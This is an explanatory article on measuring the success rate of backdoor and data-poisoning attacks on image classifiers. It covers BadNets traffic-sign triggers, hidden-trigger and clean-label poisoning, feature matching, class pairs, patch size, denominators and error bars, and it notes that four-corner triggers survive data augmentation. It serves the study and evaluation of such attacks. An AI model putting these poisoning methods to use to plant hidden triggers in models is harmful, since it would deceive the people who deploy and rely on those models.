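# How the success rate of backdoor attacks is measured: patch size, class pairs and training from scratch

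## What a backdoor attack is and how its success rate is calculated

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. There the trigger is usually a patch, a small square of pixels pasted onto the picture. Researchers measure the strength of an attack by its success rate, the percentage of triggered test images that the poisoned model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. To calculate it, they must decide on the patch size, the classes, which images to count and how to train the model. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that such decisions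 greatly change the results.

In the best-known example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) attacked a system that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They first copied photographs of stop signs from the training data, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each sign, and labelled the copies "speed limit". A network trained on the enlarged set learned to recognise the real signs, but it also learned that a yellow square means a speed limit.

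In the second stage, at test time, Gu and colleagues added the yellow square to images of stop signs the network had not seen in training, and it labelled 90.3% of them as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data, so a customer who checked it only on ordinary photographs would have noticed almost no difference. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

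In that scenario, the attacker trains the model for the victim. In most later work, the attacker alters only the training data, and an unsuspecting victim trains the model. The resulting model is called the victim model in both cases. The source class is the one whose images the attacker wants the model to misclassify (stop signs), and the target class is the one the attacker wants it to output instead (speed limits). Together they form a class pair.

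### Three ways to poison the data

The stop-sign attack is label-flipped, meaning that each poisoned photograph shows a stop sign with the trigger but is labeled as a speed limit sign. The model learns to link the trigger to the wrong label very easily, but the attack is also easy to catch, because anyone who looks through the training set can see the mislabeled stop signs.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves every label correct, so a speed-limit sign is still labelled as a speed-limit sign. Pasting a yellow square on the sign teaches the model little by itself, because the model can learn the label from the sign without relying much on the square. Turner, Tsipras and Madry therefore proposed distorting each picture slightly, so that a classifier has trouble recognising its contents, and then adding the patch. Schwarzschild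 and colleagues re-implemented this method for their benchmark. Someone inspecting the pictures could still find the patch.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, also removed the patch from the training data. Their poisoned pictures look like ordinary members of the target class and carry the correct label, but small changes to their pixels give them features similar to those of source-class images with the patch. Features are the list of numbers that the network's earlier layers compute from a picture and that the last layer uses to pick a class. The patch first appears at test time.

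Any success rate should be reported with two limits on the attacker, the poison budget and the perturbation bound. The poison budget is the number of training examples the attacker may alter. The standard dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a budget of 1% is 500 images. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the most the attacker may change any pixel value in a poisoned image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 16/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 16. The bound matters for clean-label and hidden-trigger attacks, which depend on the poisoned images looking harmless. It would rule out the yellow square in the training photographs, because the sticker changes the pixels under it by far more than 16.

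### How the victim trains, and what the attacker knows

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random weights and learns all of them from the poisoned data. A victim who fine-tunes end to end starts with a network already trained on other data and updates every weight. With frozen features, the victim trains only the last layer and leaves the rest of the pretrained network unchanged.

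For an attacker who works on features, a frozen feature extractor is the most convenient case, because the attacker can prepare the poison with exactly the features the victim will use. If the victim trains from scratch, the features do not exist yet when the attacker makes the poison, and the poison itself partly influences how they form. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) calls training from scratch the most challenging setting for evaluating an attack.

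"Transfer learning" can refer to two different experiments, which are easy to confuse. Saha and colleagues started with a clean pretrained network and poisoned the data used for fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues also tested the reverse. They put the backdoor into the American sign network, then retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs, as a victim might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. This loss of accuracy doesn't require any particular wrong answer, so it should not be listed with attack success rates.

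An attacker who cannot see the victim's network usually prepares the poison on a stand-in, called a surrogate model. Tests fall into three levels of attacker knowledge, based on how closely the surrogate matches the victim. In a white-box test, the attacker has the victim's weights. In a grey-box test, the attacker knows the network's architecture, or design, but not its weights. Souri and colleagues implement this by giving both models the same architecture but separate random starting weights. In a black-box test, the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights.

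How much the attacker can know about the victim depends on how the victim is trained. A white-box test of a victim trained from scratch is almost contradictory, because the victim's weights don't exist until the attacker has finished. The white-box columns in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore refer to frozen-feature transfer, where the attacker has the same network the victim later uses. A simple label-flipped attack needs no surrogate, because pasting a square and changing a label requires no knowledge of the victim.

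### The formula

The same fraction serves for the two common kinds of backdoor. Write *f* for the poisoned model, *T(x)* for the test image *x* with the trigger added, *t* for the target class, and *D* for the set of test images that count. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in } D \text{ for which } f(T(x)) = t}{\text{number of images in } D}$$

In an all-to-one attack, the trigger is meant to work on images of every class except the target *t*, so *D* is all the test images whose true class is not *t*. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) defines *D* this way. In a source-specific attack, the trigger only has to work on one class, so *D* is the test images of that class. Souri and colleagues measure their attack this way, over all the patched source images in the validation set. If a trigger meant for stop signs has no effect on warning signs,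 those failures lower its success rate considerably under the all-to-one rule but aren't counted under the source-specific rule.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, study backdoors in which one trigger sends different classes to different targets, for instance each class to the next one on the list. The target *t* in the formula then depends on the image's true class instead of being fixed. Such backdoors are harder to plant. With 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, they report a success rate of 87.8% when all classes share one target (all-to-one) and 43.8% when each of the ten classes has its own.

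The numerator counts only images that the model assigns to the target class, not all misclassified images. Gu and colleagues built a second sign network to give any incorrect answer on signs marked with the yellow square, and its accuracy on those signs fell to 1.3%. The other 98.7% did not necessarily go to a class the attacker chose. The share of images that land in some other wrong class is often small. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Souri and colleagues, the poisoned models classified 14.86% of patched source images correctly and 82.05% as the target class, which leaves about 3% in other classes.

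Papers also differ in whether a higher or lower number means a more successful attack. Gu and colleagues report the error rate on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, so their very low error rates mean the attacks were very successful.

An attack success rate means little without clean accuracy, the share of untriggered test images that the poisoned model classifies correctly. A model that labels every image "speed limit" has an attack success rate of 100%, but with ten equally common classes its clean accuracy is 10%, and no victim would deploy it. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, the customer tests the delivered model on held-out data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a set level. Clean accuracy should be compared with that of a model trained the same way on clean data, and an average can hide damage to one class. When Gu and colleagues used a picture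 of a bomb as the trigger instead of the yellow square, the success rate rose to 94.2% and average clean accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on unmarked speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Riaz and Yu caution that a low success rate shows only that the trigger seldom works as it stands, not that nobody planted a backdoor. They took models with a working backdoor and trained them further on triggered images with the correct labels, which lowered the success rate as far as they wished. Triggered images on these models still needed fewer steps of deliberate optimisation to reach the target class than comparable images on clean models did, which suggests that some of the backdoor remained.

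### Images, runs and class pairs

A reported success rate is usually an average, which can be taken over test images, runs or class pairs. An average over images uses a single trained model. A run is one full cycle of preparing the poison, training a victim model and testing it. A class pair is a source class and a different target class, so ten classes give 90 pairs.

Testing on more images makes the measurement of one model more precise. It doesn't show whether a second model, trained on the same poisoned data from different random weights, would behave similarly, or whether it is harder to make a model classify trucks as frogs than cats as dogs.

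The average success rate of 82.05% reported by Souri and colleagues comes from 24 runs, each with a randomly drawn class pair and patch. They give a standard error of 5.80 percentage points (the standard error is the usual estimate of how far an average might be off by chance). The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so the average is based on about 24,000 predictions. Treating those as independent trials would give a standard error of about 0.25 points, more than twenty times too small, because the images within a run share one model, patch and class pair, and the attack tends to succeed or fail on them together. A standard error of 5.80 points over 24 runs implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by about 28 points.

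Schwarzschild and colleagues average most of their figures over 100 independent trials, far more than 24, but each trial attacks only one image and counts as a success or a failure. A 50% success rate measured this way has a standard error of 5 points, so a gap of three or four points between two attacks is within the noise.

Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of source and target digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Even the least successful pair, in which a 1 was meant to be read as a 5, failed on only 0.09% of the triggered images. The choice of pair hardly matters when a label-flipped attack works this well on all of them. If some pairs succeed and others fail, though, a result from one favourable pair doesn't show how well the attack works on the others, however many images were tested.

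The figure after the "±" sign also means different things in different papers. Wang and colleagues report 97.4 ± 0.1 for an all-to-one attack, where 0.1 is the standard deviation over five repeats of the same setting. Souri and colleagues report a standard error over runs with newly drawn class pairs. Because the two figures measure different kinds of variation, they don't show that one attack is sixty times steadier than the other.

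### What belongs in the denominator

An all-to-one success rate excludes images that already belong to the target class. If the target class is "frog", the attacker gains nothing when the model classifies a triggered image of a frog as "frog".

Suppose a test set has ten classes with 1,000 images each, and the model's clean accuracy is 95% in every class. If the trigger sends 4,500 of the 9,000 images outside the target class to that class, the success rate is 50%. Now suppose the evaluator forgets to remove the target class. The model classifies about 950 of that class's 1,000 images correctly, and these count as successful attacks. The calculated rate rises to (4,500 + 950) / 10,000, or 54.5%.

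The distortion is greater for weaker attacks. If a trigger has no effect, then, ignoring other errors, no image moves into the target class and the true rate is zero. The careless count still includes 950 of the 10,000 images, which gives a rate of 9.5%. An attack with a true rate of 95% scores 95% under either count. Because the error inflates the rates of weak attacks but has little effect on strong ones, it is easy to miss when many published rates are above 90%.

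The useless trigger's success rate also depends on the number of classes. It would be almost 32% with the three classes in the road-sign experiment, but less than 0.1% with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

In a test with 20 ImageNet classes, Saha and colleagues tried to make a model classify images of any class as one target class. They state that they added the patch only to images from the other classes, and the attack succeeded on 30.7% of these. If a multi-target attack instead tries to shift every class to the next one on the list, no image starts out in its own target class, so all 10,000 images in the example would count.

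### What a clean model would do

Even with the correct denominator, the success rate still overstates the effect of poisoning, because an unpoisoned model would also put some triggered images in the target class. The model makes ordinary mistakes, and the patch causes more of them by covering part of the object or by happening to look like something else.

In the ten-class example, a 5% error rate on 9,000 images gives 450 ordinary mistakes. If these fall evenly over the nine wrong classes, 50 images reach the target class, a rate of about 0.6%. Saha and colleagues mention a different baseline, random chance, which is 5% for a model guessing among 20 classes. A competent clean model would send far less than 5% of images to the target class, unless the patch itself causes those errors.

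Experimenters have to measure whether the patch alone changes the predictions of a clean model, one with no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues tested their clean sign network on signs carrying a trigger, its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 72.6%. A sticker alone can therefore cause noticeable errors, but these figures are not a false success rate because they don't show which wrong class the signs were assigned to. Souri and colleagues, using small patches on CIFAR-10, measured a success rate of almost zero on a clean model.

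To isolate the effect of the poisoning, researchers can train a second model in the same way on clean data, test it on the same triggered images, and subtract its success rate from the poisoned model's. If the poisoned model assigns 50% of the images to the target class and the clean model assigns 20%, the poisoning accounts for 30 percentage points. Papers should report both rates, because 95% and 65% also differ by 30 points. In that case the patch causes most of the misclassifications without any poisoning, and an attacker who can add it to images would hardly need a backdoor. The subtraction matters most for large patches, but it is also an easy way to confirm that a small patch has little effect on its own.

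### Patch size as a share of the image

Papers give patch size in pixels, but how much of the image a patch covers also depends on the image's size. CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels, while ImageNet networks commonly take 224×224 images. Patch area, the number of pixels in the patch divided by the number in the image, is a fairer measure.

| Image size | Patch | Pixels in the patch | Share of the image |
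|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3×3 | 9 | 0.88% |
| 32×32 | 5×5 | 25 | 2.44% |
| 32×32 | 8×8 | 64 | 6.25% |
| 224×224 | 25×25 | 625 | 1.25% |
| 224×224 | 30×30 | 900 | 1.79% |
| 224×224 | 45×45 | 2,025 | 4.04% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues compare the three smallest of these patch sizes and choose 5×5 for their benchmark, while Souri and colleagues use the three largest on ImageNet. A 30×30 patch covers less than a third as much of its image as an 8×8 patch does, because its image is much larger. When the image size is fixed, side length understates the difference in coverage, since going from 3×3 to 8×8 multiplies the area by about seven.

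A trigger's area is only a rough measure of how conspicuous it is, since what the patch covers also matters. The single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used on handwritten digits covers 0.13% of a 28×28 image, and it worked almost every time. It sat in a corner that is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could be confused with a triggered one. In the road-sign work, they scaled the sticker to the size of the sign, which may fill only a small part of the photograph, so the relevant figure is the percentage of the sign that the sticker covers.

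### Two meanings of "target"

The word "target" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Saha and colleagues call the attacked class the source and the class the attacker wants as output the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues use "target" for the attacked image or class. Their "base" class is the one whose training images the attacker alters, and it is often also the class the attacker wants as output.

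Both papers use the word "target", but with different meanings, and their examples are easy to confuse because they involve the same animals and vehicles. One of the CIFAR-10 pairs that Saha and colleagues list has "frog" as source and "plane" as target, which means the model should call a frog with the patch on it a plane. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe an older poisoning attack without a trigger, with "airplane" as target and "frog" as base. In that attack, the model should call the plane a frog.

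*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses "target" in two senses. A "target image" is a picture the attacker wants misclassified, while the "target class" of a backdoor is the label the attacker wants the model to assign. Readers comparing class pairs across papers should check which class receives the patch at test time, because frog-to-plane and plane-to-frog attacks are separate experiments and may have different success rates.

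## Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks: success measured on a frozen network

Saha and colleagues released their hidden-trigger attack in 2019 and presented it at AAAI in 2020. Researchers who later tried it under their own conditions got much lower success rates. Part of the gap arises because, in the original tests, the victim kept almost all of the attacker's network and usually used it to distinguish only two classes.

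### Why matching features works on a frozen network

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced feature matching in an attack without a trigger. The attacker chose one test image, such as a fish, and slightly altered a photograph of a dog until the network computed nearly the same features for both. The altered photograph still looked like a dog and kept that label, but a model trained on it labelled the fish a dog. Saha and colleagues turned this into a backdoor by matching features with many patched source-class images instead of one test image, so that the poison would also work on patched images the attacker had never seen.

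The reason it works on a frozen network takes one line of algebra. Write φ(*x*) for the features that the frozen layers compute from an image *x*. With two classes, the last layer calculates a score, *w*·φ(*x*) + *b*, and chooses the target class if the score is positive. The victim learns only *w* and *b*. For a poisoned training image *p* and a patched source image *s*,

$$|\text{score}(p) - \text{score}(s)| \le \lVert w \rVert \cdot \lVert \varphi(p) - \varphi(s) \rVert$$

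The attacker has already made the last distance small, so the two images get similar scores unless the victim learns very large weights. Training pushes *p* to the target side because *p* has the target label, and *s* usually ends up on the same side even though the victim never trained on it.

Shafahi and colleagues took InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image and a single poisoned training image, and it succeeded every time. The decision boundary, which separates the two classes in feature space, rotated by 23 degrees on average, putting the poisoned image on the side that matched its label. Most of the rotation came in the first pass through the training data, so the attack may not depend much on how well the victim tunes the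 rest of training.

They also warn that a perfect score is not generally possible. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

### Why the advantage is lost when the features change

In a second experiment, Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a smaller CIFAR-10 network, starting from pretrained weights. They altered a frog image to match the features of an airplane. This time the decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed until the poisoned frog had frog-like features again, so the network could label it correctly without moving the airplane into the frog class. Training had changed φ in the inequality, and the distance the attacker had reduced was no longer small.

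They raised the success rate to as much as 60% by using about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the image under attack. But the victim still started with trained features. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker can match only a surrogate's features, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that a small distance in one network's feature space does not guarantee a small distance in another's.

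Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) point out in *MetaPoison* that feature matching works only if the attacker knows the feature extractor and the extractor changes little after the poison is added, so it fails when the victim trains from scratch. Their own method simulates a few steps of the victim's training. When they prepared poison on a single network, it fitted that network's weights too closely and failed on newly initialised networks, so they prepared it on 24 networks at different stages of training.

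The problem persists in newer work. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) studies a different attack, in which the attacker poisons the pretrained network itself and the victim later fine-tunes it. When a network pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on RESISC, a collection of aerial photographs, a trigger optimised against several simulated fine-tuned networks reached a high success rate, but one optimised only to match the target class's features did not.

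When Souri and colleagues later tried the hidden-trigger attack on networks trained from scratch, its average success rate was 4.09%.

### The original experiments

Saha and colleagues ran most of their ImageNet tests on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They matched features at the second-to-last layer, and the victim then retrained only the last layer. These were white-box tests with frozen features, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note in their survey of experimental designs.

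The main settings were as follows.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 30×30 pixels | 8×8 pixels |
| Patch position | random | lower right corner |
| Perturbation bound | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Poisoned images | 100 | 800 |
| Layers the victim retrained | last layer only | last layer only |

The CIFAR-10 patch covers a much larger share of its image than the patch in the other column, and it always sits in the same place. A higher success rate on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that small images are easier to attack.

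The poison counts are large relative to the training sets. The ImageNet victim had about 800 clean training images for each of its two classes, so 100 poisoned images made up roughly 6% of its training data and more than a tenth of the target class. On CIFAR-10, 800 poisoned images would be 1.6% of the full training set, but they make up at least 7% of a two-class training set, because two classes have only 10,000 training images between them. Both the 6% and the 7% are much larger than the 1% that Souri and colleagues allow in their main CIFAR-10 tests.

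Saha and colleagues also let the victim retrain more than the last layer, this time matching features at an earlier layer that stayed frozen. The attack weakened as the victim retrained more layers, but the poisoned models still did far worse on patched images than on ordinary ones. This test only loosens the restriction, because the layers below the matched one were still those of the attacker's network.

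The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) considers this scenario quite realistic, since most people who reuse a pretrained network start from one of a few standard public ones, which an attacker can also download. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the original experiments were not really transfer learning. People usually fine-tune a network for a new task, but here the pretraining and fine-tuning data overlapped, so the network had already learned the classes it was retrained on. An attacker may well know the victim's starting network, but the experiments don't show how well the attack works when the victim's task is new to that network.

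### What the scores mean with two classes

The main results come from two-class classifiers. For each class pair, Saha and colleagues trained a model to separate the source class from the target class, pasted the patch on held-out source images, and reported the percentage the model still classified correctly. A lower percentage means a stronger attack. With only two classes, the model assigns every misclassified source image to the target class, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

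| Class pairs | Accuracy on patched source images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random ImageNet pairs | about 44% | about 56% |
| Ten hand-picked ImageNet pairs | about 43% | about 57% |
| Ten ImageNet pairs of dog breeds | about 42% | about 58% |
| Ten random CIFAR-10 pairs | about 18% | about 82% |

The 44% is lower when the attack works better, so listing it as a success rate would get both the value and the direction wrong. Converting it to a success rate is only safe with two classes, because with more classes a misclassified image may not be assigned to the target class.

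The second complication is that guessing between two equally likely classes already puts 50% of the patched images in the target class, so the 56% success rate is only six points above chance. With ten classes, guessing would give 10%. The high chance level makes it hard to tell whether the poison trained the model to associate the patch with the target class, as a backdoor is supposed to, or left it unable to classify patched images reliably, which can also produce a success rate of around 50% in a two-class test.

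The attack's effect is much clearer in comparison with clean models. Models trained on clean data correctly classified roughly 95% or more of the patched source images in every group, and about 99% for the random ImageNet pairs, so the patch alone had almost no effect. Poisoning raised the share of patched images classified as the target class from about 1% to 56%, which is a very large increase even though 56% is close to chance.

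Scores for the random ImageNet pairs typically lay about 15 points from their average, so the standard error for ten pairs is nearly 5 points. The average of 56% is therefore hardly distinguishable from the 50% expected from random guessing between the two classes, but it is more than ten standard errors above the clean models' 1%. The ImageNet results are strong evidence that the poison damages the model's recognition of patched images, but weak evidence that it reliably steers them to the target. The 82% on CIFAR-10 is much harder to explain as the model confusing the two classes.

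A simple rescaling helps when tests have different numbers of classes. If *r* is the success rate and *c* the rate from guessing, then (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the attack achieved:

- For the random ImageNet pairs, 56% becomes 12%.
- For the random CIFAR-10 pairs, 82% becomes 64%.
- For the test with 20 ImageNet classes and patched images from all the other classes, 30.7% becomes about 27%.

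By this measure the 20-class result is better than the two-class result on ImageNet, although its raw success rate is only slightly more than half as high. The raw percentages are therefore a poor way to judge which result is more impressive. The better result doesn't prove that the attack was stronger with 20 classes, because the two tests differ in other ways.

A two-class test doesn't necessarily overstate an attack's success rate. When Shafahi and colleagues added a cat class to their test with dogs and fish, their attack still succeeded every time. But a ten-class success rate can't be calculated from a two-class one, because with ten classes a patched image has to score higher for the target class than for all nine others. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the CIFAR-10 test by fine-tuning on the whole dataset and got 69%. Their model had ten classes, so the lower rate is not a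 failure to reproduce the original 82%.

### Did the attack need hand-picked pairs?

Two later papers give conflicting accounts of the class pairs. Souri and colleagues write that the method "is only effective on hand selected class pairs", and cite both the original paper and the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Schwarzschild and colleagues, however, credit Saha and colleagues with testing randomised pairs, but complain that they "only show results for ten trials on CIFAR-10".

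The original experiments contradict the first claim. Saha and colleagues drew ten random class pairs from ImageNet and ten from CIFAR-10. They also hand-picked ten ImageNet pairs to control how closely the classes were related in meaning, and used pairs of dog breeds to test classes that look alike. On ImageNet, the hand-picked pairs scored about one point higher on average than the random ones, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either average. The best result came from random pairs on CIFAR-10.

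The rest of Souri and colleagues' sentence is better supported. They say the attack works only if the victim's pretrained network is fixed and known to the attacker, which describes the main experiments in "Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks" well. When they tested the attack themselves, they drew class pairs at random but also trained the victims from scratch, so the very low score they found can't be attributed to the choice of pairs.

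The complaint about ten trials is correct for CIFAR-10 but leaves out the ImageNet pairs. Each trial in the benchmark tested a single image, whereas each of the ten original trials tested a separate class pair on many patched images. The original trials therefore contain much more information than ten single successes or failures, but they cover only ten of the 90 possible CIFAR-10 pairs. Their scores typically differed from the average by about 14 points, so the 82% average has a standard error of between 4 and 5 points. That is precise enough to show that the attack worked on a frozen two-class network, but too coarse to rank it against another attack that scored a few points higher or lower.

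## The 2021 unified benchmark: older attacks re-tested one condition at a time

By 2020, researchers had published high success rates for several poisoning attacks, but almost no two came from the same kind of experiment. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four of these experiments in one framework, then changed one condition at a time, such as the patch, the network or the amount of data. They then proposed fixed rules for testing new attacks.

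Two of the four attacks are backdoors. They are the hidden-trigger attack and the method of Turner, Tsipras and Madry, which distorts pictures from the target class and pastes a patch on them. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the second method the clean-label backdoor. The other two attacks have no trigger and try to change the label of one particular test image. Feature collision is the frog-and-airplane method of Shafahi and colleagues. Convex polytope, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, makes several poisoned images whose features surround those of the attacked image. The attacks without triggers matter here because some conditions, including the choice of class pair, were tested only on them.

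### Four attacks and four designs

Schwarzschild and colleagues began by tabulating the conditions that the original researchers had tried.

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim training | frozen features, end-to-end fine-tuning | frozen features, end-to-end fine-tuning | from scratch | frozen features |
| Attacker's knowledge | white-box | grey-box, black-box | black-box | white-box |
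| Data augmentation | no | no | yes | no |
| Smallest perturbation bound | none | 25.5/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

A single experiment was enough for an entry in the table, so the designs overlap even less than the table suggests. The tests of the two backdoors had no form of victim training and no level of attacker knowledge in common. Only the clean-label backdoor was tested with data augmentation, the standard practice of training on randomly flipped or shifted copies of each image.

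The rebuilt experiments, which serve as baselines for everything that follows, all used CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Victim | Poisoned images | Patch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | AlexNet variant, fine-tuned end to end | 50 of 50,000 | none | 92% ± 2.71 |
| Convex polytope | ResNet-18, last layer only | 5 of 500 | none | 88% ± 3.25 |
| Clean-label backdoor | narrow ResNet, from scratch | 500 of 50,000 | 3×3 | 86% ± 3.47 |
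| Hidden-trigger backdoor | AlexNet variant, last layer only | 800 of 50,000 | 8×8 | 69% ± 4.62 |

ResNet-18 is a widely used image classifier, and the narrow ResNet is a slimmer network of the same type. All the baselines, including the one for the clean-label backdoor, left out data augmentation, an omission that matters a great deal.

The hidden-trigger baseline is 69% in the final version of the paper but 59% ± 4.92 in an earlier version. Several other hidden-trigger results appear in tables that show the change from 59%, so the comparisons below use 59% as the baseline for those results.

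### One patched image per trial

For each trial, Schwarzschild and colleagues randomly drew an attacked image, a target class and a set of images to poison. If the experiment used a pretrained network, they also drew one of ten copies trained from different starting weights. In a backdoor trial, they put the patch on the single attacked image. The trial succeeded if the victim assigned that image to the target class.

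They also write that their backdoors target whole classes, but the scores show that no trial tests every image in the source class. With 100 trials and one network, every backdoor score is a whole percentage, as a count out of 100 must be. Averages over a thousand patched images per trial would nearly always leave decimals.

The error bars follow from the same design. Each trial is worth 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true success rate is *p*, a single outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *N* independent outcomes divides that variance by *N*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

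$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For the hidden-trigger baseline, *p* is 0.69 and *N* is 100. The formula gives √(0.2139 / 100) = 0.0462, or 4.62 percentage points, which matches the published figure.

The formula gives misleadingly small errors for rates near 0% or 100%, so the benchmark sets *p* to one half when there are fewer than five successes or failures. This is why some scores read "1% ± 5". The 5 is a deliberate overestimate, so such a score is more informative than it looks. If an attack's true rate were 5%, 100 trials would yield at most one success only about 4% of the time.

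Random class pairs don't invalidate the formula. Suppose pair *i* has its own success rate *pᵢ*, and the average over pairs is *p*. The variance of one trial then has two parts, the chance variation within a pair and the differences between pairs, and they add up to the same total as before:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_i) = p(1-p)$$

So the printed error already accounts for differences between pairs and, by the same argument, between newly trained victims. It doesn't account for the reuse of ten pretrained networks across 100 trials, which makes the trials somewhat less independent than the formula assumes.

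Because each trial tests only one image, a 50% score could mean that every poisoned model misclassifies half of the patched images, or that half of the models misclassify nearly all of them and the rest almost none. The trials also can't show which class pairs are easy, because 100 trials spread over 90 pairs give about one image per pair.

Testing more images would have added very little computing time. In the finished benchmark, 100 trials of training from scratch took about 455 hours on graphics processors, almost all of it spent on training. Once a victim model is trained, testing a thousand patched images instead of one takes seconds. The CIFAR-10 runs by Souri and colleagues averaged 82% and typically lay 28 points from that average. With that much variation between runs, 100 single-image trials would measure the average about as precisely as 55 trials that each test the whole source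 class. Single-image testing therefore wastes training time, but 100 such trials are still more precise than 24 whole-class runs. The single-image rule's one advantage is that it puts backdoors on the same scale as attacks that target only one image.

### Patch size and patch picture

The original experiments used an 8×8 patch for the hidden-trigger attack and a 3×3 patch for the clean-label backdoor. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both attacks at three patch sizes.

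| Attack | 3×3 | 5×5 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger | 20% | 33% | 69% |
| Clean-label | 86% | 97% | 100% |

The clean-label backdoor's success rate is 17 points higher when each attack uses its original patch size, and 66 points higher when both use 3×3 patches. A reader who compared the two published attacks without checking patch size would have greatly underestimated the difference. The 66-point gap still doesn't show which attack is stronger in general, because one victim trained from scratch and the other retrained only its last layer.

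The clean-label scores rise less because they have little room to improve. Failures drop from 14 in 100 to 3 and then to none, which is a large improvement but looks modest as a success rate.

The hidden-trigger row may mix two sets of runs, because its 20% and 33% are the same in both versions of the paper while the 8×8 baseline changed from 59% to 69%. The upward trend holds with either baseline, since even 59% is nearly four standard errors above 33%. (The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.) It is less clear how much of the increase comes from the backdoor, because the patch-size table has no row for a clean model tested with the same patches.

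The picture used as a patch matters as well as its size. The two attacks used different pictures, so Schwarzschild and colleagues swapped them and resized each to fit. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2%, even though its patch was still 3×3. A rule that fixes only the patch's dimensions therefore leaves out a property that can determine whether the attack works.

The hidden-trigger attack scored 51% with the other picture, which the swap table lists as a fall of 8 points. That implies a baseline of 59%, so the table evidently uses the older figure rather than the 69% in the final version. An 8-point fall is about one standard error and could easily be chance, but the fall from 69% is 18 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, and probably isn't.

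### Why augmentation ruined the clean-label backdoor

The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 1% when Schwarzschild and colleagues added data augmentation and normalization (rescaling pixel values to a standard range) to the victim's training. They conclude that such attacks may be far less effective against a real practitioner than their inventors suggested. But the clean-label attack's inventors had already found this problem and a remedy.

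In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) trained their victim models from scratch on CIFAR-10 and measured the success rate over all test images outside the target class. They first confirmed that a patch on correctly labelled images does little by itself. Even when they patched 1,250 of the 5,000 training images in the target class, only one of the ten target classes gave a success rate above 50%.

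The more effective of their two distortion methods changes an image's pixels, within a limit, to raise the error of an independently trained classifier as much as possible. With this method, 75 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the target classes. Tsipras and colleagues also measured the victim's error on the poisoned training images with the patch removed. The error stayed high throughout training, which is good evidence that the victim relied on the patch to label those images.

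They then trained victim models with and without augmentation, using "frog" as the target class. Without augmentation, a patch in one corner worked about as well as copies of it in all four corners. With augmentation, the one-corner patch became essentially ineffective, while the four-corner version worked better than before. Random flips move a single patch to the other side of the image, and random crops can cut it off, so it rarely appears intact during training in the place where the attacker will put it at test time. Four mirrored copies look the same after a flip, and a crop can't remove them all. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that augmentation helped the four-corner trigger by making the training task harder, which makes the model more likely to rely on the trigger as a shortcut.

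Schwarzschild and colleagues used a single patch in the lower right corner. Their 1% success rate is roughly what the earlier experiment would lead us to expect, so it doesn't show that augmentation defeats the method in general. Normalization is unlikely to be the main cause, since Tsipras and colleagues also standardized each image in the test where the four-corner trigger succeeded.

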